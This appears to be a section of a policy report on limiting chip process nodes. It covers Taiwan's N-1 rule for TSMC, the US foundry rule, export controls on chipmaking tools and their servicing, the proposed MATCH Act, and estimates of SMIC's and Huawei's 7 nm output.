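Taiwan restricts TSMC for nearly the opposite reason. It wants to keep the newest process on the island so that other countries continue to depend on Taiwan for their best chips. The press calls this the "silicon shield".

Officials usually describe the rule as "N-1". If TSMC's newest process in Taiwan is generation N, its overseas fabs may use the previous generation or anything older. The limit therefore advances whenever TSMC introduces a new process in Taiwan, and the rule doesn't slow the development of more advanced processes.

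Ministers have described the N-1 rule inconsistently. J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, told a parliamentary committee that TSMC could not yet make 2 nm chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese law prevents TSMC from producing 2nm chips overseas*. Kuo later dismissed such limits as "old-time rules" and said private businesses should decide for themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*. But in March 2025 another minister, Liu Chin-ching, confirmed that N-1 applied to TSMC's latest American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025).

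Parliament then strengthened the policy by amending a law to let the authorities reject or cancel overseas investments that endanger national security or damage the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. TweakTown's *Taiwan government enforces 'silicon shield' by restricting TSMC from exporting high-end tech* adds that the government planned a penalty for breaking N-1. For a company building fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars, losing approval for one is probably a more serious threat than the penalty.

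Officials have since described a stricter rule, "N-2", which would keep overseas fabs two generations behind. *Taiwan Reaffirms N-2 Export Limits, Keeping TSMC's Cutting Edge at Home*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the economy ministry's Investment Commission reviews larger projects under existing law. According to Tom's Hardware, deputy science minister Lin Fa-cheng said that if TSMC developed a 1.2 nm or 1.4 nm process at home, only its 1.6 nm process could go abroad. His example leaves it unclear how generations are counted, because 1.6 nm is two steps behind 1.2 nm but only one step behind 1.4 nm.

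How officials resolve this uncertainty could determine what TSMC may make in Arizona. Its first fab there makes chips of the 5 nm generation, and TSMC reportedly plans to make 3 nm chips in volume at the site in 2027. While 2 nm is the newest process in Taiwan, an N-1 rule would allow that plan and an N-2 rule would forbid it. But A16 is also due in 2027, and if officials count it as a new generation, 3 nm will be two generations behind and legal under N-2. A16 is at most 10% denser than N2P, the 2 nm version that TSMC will sell alongside it, so officials could reasonably count it as a new generation or as a variant of 2 nm. A rule based on generations needs either someone with the authority to settle such questions or a physical measure that makes them unnecessary.

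TSMC's overseas production has stayed behind its production in Taiwan, so in that sense the rule has held. It is hard to know how much the rule contributed, because TSMC has its own reasons to start each new process near its engineers there.

### The US foundry rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering foundries, or contract chipmakers, and the firms that package their chips, after the discovery that dies made by TSMC had reached Huawei. BIS can regulate a factory in Taiwan because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

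BIS previously told foundries to be suspicious of any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limit, so it replaced the warning with the presumption that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer is a restricted AI chip. The presumption applies to packaging firms as well as foundries. It also treats the chip as one meant for data centres. Without this, ArentFox Schiff explains, many chips for other uses would escape the worldwide licence requirement.

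There are three ways to rebut the presumption:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance. The first approved list had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and Boeing. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could qualify temporarily as "authorised" if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
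- An approved packaging firm confirms the same thing. The first list had 24 of these.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The increase lets ordinary chips keep improving, which a freeze would be meant to prevent.

To estimate the transistor count, the foundry multiplies the density its process can achieve by the area of the die, then adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. With Stratechery's densities, a die on TSMC's 16 nm process would have to be about 1,040 mm² to hold 30 billion transistors, which is more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure. On the 7 nm process it would have to be about 330 mm², and on N3E 139 mm². Real chips have fewer transistors than this method gives, so in borderline cases BIS lets the company estimate the number from the design file.

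Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they sell to authorised designers, including product names and quantities. They fill in a questionnaire about each such customer, including any warning signs, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Companies that apply for the approved lists must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and BIS can suspend or revoke their approval.

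Upgrading a fab doesn't violate this rule. TSMC can move to 2 nm or A16, and a fab that goes from 28 nm to 16 nm can still export its chips if it rebuts the presumption that they are restricted AI chips or meets the licence requirements for such chips. Shipping without a required licence carries the usual penalties for export violations, including fines and, for deliberate violations, prison.

According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the foundry rule was still in effect in mid-2026, although the Trump administration had informally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a companion measure that required licences for AI chips worldwide. BIS postponed the designers' deadline to the end of 2026 partly because it needed more time to process applications, according to its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). A worldwide freeze would create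 far more paperwork, and its staff would have to judge manufacturing processes as well as companies.

### From particular fabs to a general freeze

All these rules work because the company could lose something it values. Intel could lose its subsidy, Samsung its supply of parts, and TSMC its permission to invest abroad. SMIC gets no American subsidy, and Washington already restricts the tools it can buy, which leaves fewer threats to use against it. Including SMIC in a freeze would require either a new threat or a concession to China, such as access to tools.

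The plants were also easy to identify. The CHIPS agreements record the capacity of each existing fab in China, and the validated end-user list named the sites that could receive equipment. Officials could therefore start with a known location and an owner who responded to them. None of the four rules includes a way to find an undeclared fab.

Governments have the strongest control over a fab when it depends on outside tools, and the licences for the fabs in China use that dependence most directly. The same control could extend to much of the industry, since even TSMC relies on Dutch, American and Japanese machines. But it works best when one government controls the supplies and another country hosts the fab. The United States has both Intel's fabs and several of the main toolmakers, so if it decided to leave a freeze, it could approve its own shipments, and only its allies' control over machines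 such as ASML's would limit it.

A general freeze would also need better evidence about the manufacturing process. The guardrails rely on a certified notice, and the foundry rule relies on the chipmaker's own account of its node. Under a freeze, the chipmaker itself might cheat, so inspectors would have to measure the chips and examine the production line themselves.

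## Export controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing

A government can hold back another country's fabs without a treaty or inspections by refusing to supply the machines they need for the next node. The Netherlands began doing this to China in 2019, and the United States and Japan joined later. These controls have gone further than any other attempt to limit a whole country's process node, but they work differently from a node freeze. The three governments are trying to deny SMIC the tools to make 5 nm chips, though none of their rules forbids SMIC to make them.

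### How withholding tools caps a node

A process needs a good enough machine at every step, so a government only has to withhold the machines that the target country can't make for itself. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill now before Congress that would make this a legal test. It would cover any chipmaking tool that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The country that matters here is China, whose firms can't match ASML's lithography machines but come much closer in etching and deposition.

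Export controls are based on a list that describes tools by what they can do. Exporters need a licence to send a listed tool to certain countries. The licensing policy matters as much as the list. Officials may judge each application on its merits, refuse unless they see a strong reason to approve (a "presumption of denial"), or always refuse.

A fab also uses many ordinary machines and parts that would be impractical to list. An end-use rule covers these if the exporter knows they are going to a fab that makes advanced chips. An end-user rule applies to named customers instead. The main American example is the Entity List, to which the Commerce Department added SMIC in December 2020. The department set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. This covered few tools, since the same immersion machine can print both 28 nm and 7 nm chips.

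Since October 2022, the United States has also required American citizens, residents and companies to have a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, even if every machine and part involved is foreign. ASML at first told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later, BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in allied countries, so the rule now mainly restricts American firms.

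The Foreign Direct Product Rule can also cover foreign machines because of the chips inside them. An etching machine contains many electronic controllers, and nearly every chip in them comes from a fab that uses some American equipment. The MATCH Act would apply to foreign machines with any controlled American content, and to those whose chips were "presumptively" made with American technology. Toolmakers would find it hard to build a modern machine that met neither condition.

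If a Japanese company wants to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab, Japanese officials first check the machine against Japan's control list and allow the sale if it isn't there. The United States could still claim jurisdiction because of a chip in the machine, then block the sale because the fab makes advanced chips or belongs to a company on a US restricted list. So far it has mostly chosen not to block close allies' sales this way. When BIS wrote new foreign-product rules for chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, expecting both countries to apply their own controls.

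### The sequence of controls since 2019

The first major refusal covered only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML had a Dutch licence to ship one to a Chinese customer, but it expired in 2019 and the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew it. Later measures covered more types of tools and more chipmaking steps.

| Date | Measure | Node or tools it aimed at | What Chinese fabs could still buy |
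|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch refusal to license EUV | Nodes that need EUV, in practice 5 nm and beyond | All DUV machines and most other tools |
| October 2022 | US rules on tools, advanced fabs and US persons | 16/14 nm logic, 18 nm DRAM, 128-layer flash memory | Dutch and Japanese tools, and American tools for older nodes |
| July 2023 | Japanese licences for 23 types of tools | Tools for advanced chips, with no node named | Less capable tools |
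| September 2023 | Dutch licences for the better immersion machines | Machines that align layers to within 1.5 nm | Older immersion machines |
| October 2023 | US control on machines that align to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm | The same advanced nodes as in 2022 | The same machines, for fabs making older chips |
| December 2024 | US controls on 24 more types of tools and on HBM, with about 140 firms added to the Entity List | The same logic node, and DRAM for HBM | Dutch and Japanese tools for unrestricted plants, and servicing by allied firms |

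The American limit for logic chips has stayed at 16/14 nm, and most of the later work went into closing ways around it. One way was to buy from allied countries, whose controls came later. Japan's rules took effect nine months after the first American ones, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. Until then, Chinese fabs could buy tools from Tokyo Electron and ASML that Applied Materials and Lam Research could no longer supply.

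China can also buy machines that fall just outside the technical thresholds. The best immersion machine that ASML can still sell there aligns layers to within 1.6 nm, and the Dutch limit is 1.5 nm. The Dutch government took over the licensing of two such machines from Washington in September 2024 and added more measuring and inspection tools to its controls in April 2025. Washington, by contrast, has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

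### Whole countries and single buildings

The EUV restriction applies to all of China, so a customs officer only has to recognise the machine and the destination. Many other controls depend on which plant will use the tool. A seller can legally ship the same machine to a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips but not to one that makes 7 nm chips, and usually has to rely on the customer to say which chips it makes.

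SMIC has shown how weak this distinction can be. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described two neighbouring SMIC buildings, only one of which was subject to the American restrictions. A bridge carries wafers between them, so they can work as one fab. SMIC could buy older-chip tools for the unrestricted building while it made advanced chips in the restricted one.

The arrangement works because an advanced chip doesn't need advanced tools for every layer. The finest layers of a 7 nm chip need careful multi-patterning, but the upper wiring is coarse enough for a much older process. SMIC could print those coarse layers in the unrestricted building and save the other building's best machines for the fine ones. It could also move a machine or a box of spare parts across the bridge. An exporter would struggle to detect either practice, and an American official could prove it only with access to the site or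 good intelligence.

A countrywide control avoids this problem, but it also blocks sales to fabs that really do make older chips, which costs toolmakers a lot of revenue and makes allies harder to persuade. Plant-by-plant controls cost toolmakers less, but they require a way to check where each machine is and which wafers go through it.

The designers of a freeze would face the same choice. If the limit applied to each building separately, a company could split a forbidden process between two buildings. The limit should therefore apply to a wafer's whole production process, including steps at other sites.

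### What service engineers do

Blocking new tools still leaves a fab with the machines it already has. Those machines need constant attention, so outsiders could also control them by restricting servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs, according to ChinaTalk. These engineers do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and replace broken or worn parts.

A DUV machine's light source, for example, eventually has to be replaced, which takes at least one ASML engineer. The light source is an excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light from a gas mixture. The new laser usually comes from Cymer, an American company owned by ASML, or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

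The MATCH Act's definition of servicing goes well beyond repair and includes installation, training, software updates, remote diagnosis and "process adjustments". Process adjustments matter for a node freeze because a toolmaker's engineers can use them to help a fab get better results from a machine without changing its parts.

A fab that lost this support might slip back to an older node before its machines stopped working. If poor calibration doubled a 1.6 nm alignment error to 3.2 nm, the error would be 20% of the width of a 16 nm line but only 8% of a 40 nm line, which is about the narrowest that a single DUV exposure can print. The fab could then lose its 7 nm process and still make chips at older nodes. It could also strip some machines for parts to keep the rest accurate, which would reduce its output without changing its node. A service ban might therefore work more like a capacity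 cap at first.

American companies may not service tools at advanced Chinese fabs. The end-use rule covers the parts and software they would supply, and the restriction on US persons covers their labour. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines at these fabs, including models they can no longer sell there. That makes it hard to judge how much damage a full ban would do. American toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC in October 2022, and three years later YMTC was producing 232-layer flash memory in volume. But ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service their machines in China throughout that time.

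### Whether China could do the work itself

Some experts think that China's most advanced tools would all be inoperable within a year without servicing from ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk reports this estimate without a calculation and doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service the tools are Chinese and live in China, because both companies hire locally and the industry often uses subcontractors. If the companies left, the fabs could offer these engineers higher salaries. For some jobs, ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, who would be harder to replace.

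For a fab cut off from servicing, parts are a bigger problem than labour. An immersion machine contains lenses and precision stages that few companies can make, and one missing part can stop the whole machine. A fab could, however, stockpile parts before a ban took effect. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised suppliers already copy parts from leaked designs.

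China also depends on foreign suppliers more for some types of tool than for others. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they might process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese firms couldn't quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. China has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines. A service ban would therefore probably do the most damage in lithography, and more in its second or third year than in its first few months.

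A service ban could be a useful penalty under a node freeze, since toolmakers could withdraw their staff within days and send them back once a violator complied. The threat works only while the fab still receives servicing, so if the US government cut off SMIC's servicing now, it would have one less thing to offer or threaten when negotiating a freeze with China.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would write existing tool controls into law, extend them and push allies to adopt the same controls. Members of both parties introduced it in early April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. One part covers tools sent anywhere in China, and the other covers supplies and servicing for particular facilities.

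The original bill would have stopped sales of all DUV immersion machines to China, regardless of how accurately they align layers. It also named tools for etching at very low temperatures, for making through-silicon vias, and for depositing cobalt.

The immersion ban would limit any new Chinese fab that could not get immersion machines elsewhere to a much less advanced node than 16/14 nm. The best dry 193 nm machines have a numerical aperture of about 0.93. With a k1 of 0.28, they can print a pitch of about 116 nm in one exposure, compared with 80 nm for immersion. Intel made its 45 nm generation with dry machines, so a new fab could still reach that node, and multi-patterning might take it somewhat further. The ban would also affect Chinese companies that want immersion machines only for 28 nm chips.

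The original bill's "covered facilities" included any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips. They also included any site, whatever it makes, that belongs or has ever belonged to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, or to one of their affiliates or joint-venture partners. This would have covered both of SMIC's linked buildings, because SMIC owns them. The bill exempted existing foreign-owned fabs from the controls on advanced-node fabs and from the countrywide ban, so Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could have kept supplying their Chinese plants under the current licences.

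Allies would have had 150 days to act. By then, American officials would have had to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted equivalent controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. The United States would then have imposed its own controls on tools from the listed countries. Officials could have extended the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking real steps to comply.

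The sponsors softened the bill before the committee vote. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) made these changes:

| Provision | Bill as introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications for tools | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
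| DUV immersion machines | All, by name | All, through a reference to the export list |
| Other tools covered by name | Low-temperature etching, through-silicon vias, cobalt deposition | None |
| Chipmakers covered by name or reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |

Etching tools already on the main export lists stayed covered after the named ones were dropped, and officials could add others that passed the chokepoint test. The change to servicing was probably more important, because a licence requirement with no policy of denial would let officials keep approving ASML's service visits.

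The substitute may also have reopened the linked-building gap. It covers a facility "of any entity" among the three named chipmakers "that is restricted" by American controls. If "that is restricted" describes the company, every SMIC site is covered, but if it describes the facility, an unrestricted building next to a restricted one may not be. A court or the Commerce Department would have to decide which reading applies.

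The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, after adopting a further amendment by voice vote, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It approved several other export-control bills unanimously that day.

Its supporters then tried to attach it to Congress's annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, kept the 240-day deadline and directed officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to cover. By late August the measure was in the Senate's defence bill (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

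The combined defence bill, released on 8 December, includes a version of the MATCH Act. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that this version names DUV immersion machines and advanced bonding tools, some of which chipmakers use to stack HBM. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue rules, and American controls would extend to equipment from allies that did not match them. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would still be exempt.

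Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that this text was weaker than the original. But it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December. The House could vote that week, but the Senate also had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. If it became law on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027.

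### The dispute over the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that current rules leave gaps and are unfair to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts objects that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named firms, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. SMIC's linked buildings support the broader complaint that controls apply to some sites and not others. The sponsors also want allied toolmakers to face the same limits as American ones, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office.

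This complaint about fairness has some merit, since Tokyo Electron can service an etching machine in a fab where Lam Research can't. ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in up to 25% of a company's income. That figure is too high for ASML this year, because all its business in China brings in only about a fifth of its revenue.

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast overstates the effect of withholding these tools. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), he says China can't make its own chips without them and probably won't be able to for years. But Chinese fabs already own many DUV machines, and the bill would not remove them.

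The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed their government, and some want European measures to protect companies like ASML, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

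ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own tools. The company has an interest in saying so, because a ban would put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The argument is still plausible, because a Chinese fab that can't buy from ASML has more reason to buy a worse Chinese machine and help improve it. But China has been trying to replace foreign tools for years, so the extra incentive may be small, especially in lithography, where the main obstacle is technical.

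By the time of the committee vote, the White House and industry groups had raised concerns about new limits on chip tools (Bloomberg Law, *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026). In July, Beijing denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The United States has tried to control allied exports before. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is less likely to cause a similar rift with allies, because the United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments for years and the restrictions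 threaten sales rather than energy supplies. Both governments have also accepted American jurisdiction in some cases, to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries.

Enforcement would be difficult if the Netherlands refused to cooperate. In theory, Washington could fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, including Cymer's light sources. But Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs depend on ASML's machines, so the harshest penalty would also damage chipmaking in the United States.

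## What the controls have done to Chinese chipmaking

Since October 2022, the United States, later joined by Japan and the Netherlands, has tried to stop Chinese fabs from moving to finer processes. This is the closest there has been to a test of an imposed cap, but it differs from an agreed freeze. China never consented, so its government pays companies to get past the limit instead of enforcing it, and no inspectors visit SMIC. Chipmakers elsewhere also kept advancing, so Chinese companies could still get better chips from abroad, legally or otherwise, and SMIC was trying to catch up with TSMC while TSMC kept advancing. Under a worldwide freeze, TSMC would stay at the same node, and SMIC could catch up if it had the tools.

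The American rules of October 2022 aimed to hold Chinese logic chips at 16/14 nm, but SMIC was already selling 7 nm-class chips by the summer of 2022. The real test of export controls is the refusal since 2019 to sell China EUV machines, which has left SMIC to refine its processes with multi-patterning.

### Three generations of 7 nm

SMIC's first 7 nm-class process, N+1, appeared in 2022 in a small bitcoin-mining chip. N+2 followed in late 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, which put a Huawei-designed processor back into Huawei's flagship phones. SMIC also used N+2 for the Ascend 910B, an AI chip. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030.

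| SMIC process | First known products | Nearest TSMC process and its start | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Bitcoin-mining chip, 2022 | 7 nm, 2018 | 4 years |
| N+2 | Kirin 9000S and Ascend 910B, 2023 | 7 nm, 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030, 2025; Ascend 950, 2026 | N6, 2020 | 5 years |
| N+4 (forecast) | Ascend 970, late 2028 | 5 nm, 2020 | 8 years |

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) gives the 2018 date and also puts the gap at about five years. Stratechery dates TSMC's 7 nm process to 2019, which would shorten the first two lags by a year. TSMC was already selling 3 nm chips when N+2 appeared, and it was starting 2 nm production when N+3 appeared.

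The controls can't explain all of the five years. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC's 16 nm process, so it was far behind before the 2022 rules. The controls' effect on the process node should be more visible from now on, because TSMC used EUV for its 5 nm generation and SMIC has to match that generation without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to N+4 with the Ascend 970. The lag would then be eight years, or somewhat less if a phone chip used N+4 first.

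Huawei lost more than SMIC did. Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process. Five years later, the process used to make Huawei's newest phone chip fits about 18% fewer transistors into a given area than TSMC's 5 nm process did.

### The Kirin 9030's speed and efficiency

N+3 matches N6 in density, but the chips SMIC makes on it are slow and use a lot of power. Ahmad and Wagner rank the Kirin 9030 alongside Android flagships about three years old. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, more than five times as much per watt. heise online reports an early single-core score of 1,131 in the speed test Geekbench, compared with almost 4,000 for Apple's A19 Pro, but cautions that the result may understate the Kirin's performance.

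SMIC's process accounts for only part of this gap. The fast core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process, is 57% faster than Huawei's at similar power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because Apple designed a better core. Its clock speed is also 16% higher, which depends more on the process. The effects of design and process are hard to separate completely, because a denser process also gives designers more transistors to use in each core.

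The Kirin 9030 improved on its predecessor. Its graphics processor is 70% faster in one common test, and its smallest cores do 45% more integer work per watt. But its middle cores do 7% less per watt, because their power use rose faster than their speed. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes a significant efficiency gap with foreign rivals.

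### Yields and wafers

Public figures for SMIC's yield are mostly assumptions. Analysts agree that it is well below TSMC's, and large AI dies are affected most. In Epoch AI's stacking example, 70% of small phone dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, and about 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but less computing power in each package.

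SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for chips at similar nodes at TSMC. Engineers learn from finished wafers, so the delay probably slows improvements in yield.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) relays a newspaper report of faster growth, with 7 nm capacity doubling in 2026. SMIC is small by world standards on either account. Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025 imply about 360,000 wafers a month worldwide at the 5 nm and 3 nm generations, eight times SMIC's 45,000, and each of those wafers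 holds more transistors.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong may reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and some reports suggest that the Huawei fabs' combined output could eventually exceed SMIC's.

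### How many AI chips

The two estimates of Huawei's total output nearly agree for 2025, but for 2026 one is at least five times the other. Patel and colleagues modelled Huawei's supply of dies and HBM, and rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low. Epoch AI calculated how many chips each source of memory could support. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with Huawei's plans, that covers only the 910C.

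| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, all Ascends | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc, 910C only | – | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, all Ascends | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM will equip about 240,000 Ascends in 2026, nearly what Patel and colleagues predicted. Its overall forecast is higher largely because it includes about 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which uses phone-type memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 chips use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in this year. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

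NVIDIA sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and should make 5.9 million in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and NVIDIA's to 23 million, which would give Huawei less than 4% of NVIDIA's total. Huawei's newest Ascend chip has about half the 8-bit performance of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. Huawei's AI chips are therefore about four years behind NVIDIA's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

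### A full order book

SMIC can sell nearly everything it makes. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7% of its capacity and its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion the next quarter, with 90.8% coming from Chinese customers, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

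Those results are weaker evidence about 7 nm production than they seem. SMIC's total capacity at the end of September was equivalent to 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). That is about 500,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers, so advanced processes make up perhaps an eighth of the total. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the record quarter to AI-related orders for power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, which don't generally need 7 nm.

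The clearest evidence of a 7 nm shortage comes from chip designers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as a more immediate limit than design skill on China's efforts to replace NVIDIA. Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, is targeting 500,000 AI chips for 2026, but SMIC could only make them by giving other important customers less capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

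Memory is scarce too. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that by September Huawei had raised the price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch AI had calculated that NVIDIA's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the 950DT, assuming a 950DT price of about $20,000. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

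### Stockpiles and shell buyers

China made much of its recent output with goods bought abroad before a rule took effect or through companies that the rules didn't name. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion that year on foreign chipmaking tools, up from almost nothing in 2022. Together, these fabs, SMIC and CXMT bought more than any company except TSMC. Over half of the Huawei-linked fabs' tools came from American firms.

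Many of these purchases were technically legal, because investors can set up a new company faster than officials can add it to the Entity List. Patel and colleagues found an unlisted firm building a cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced chips that also belonged to Huawei's network. The unlisted firm could import nearly any tool, because the controls bar only a few from all of China. Patel and colleagues also describe American toolmakers supplying advanced Chinese fabs from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, which was legal as long as no Americans took part.

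In the months before Japan and the Netherlands matched American rules, Chinese fabs also rushed to order years' worth of equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled tools in advance, but it was not added.

The clearest case of stockpiling is HBM. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, of the roughly 13 million that China collected in total. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that month's shipments could equip up to 875,000 of them, more than three times as many as Chinese HBM will equip in 2026. Any freeze that gave toolmakers and fabs notice would encourage the same stockpiling.

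### The TSMC dies

The most damaging leak in the export controls came through TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found both TSMC dies and Korean HBM.

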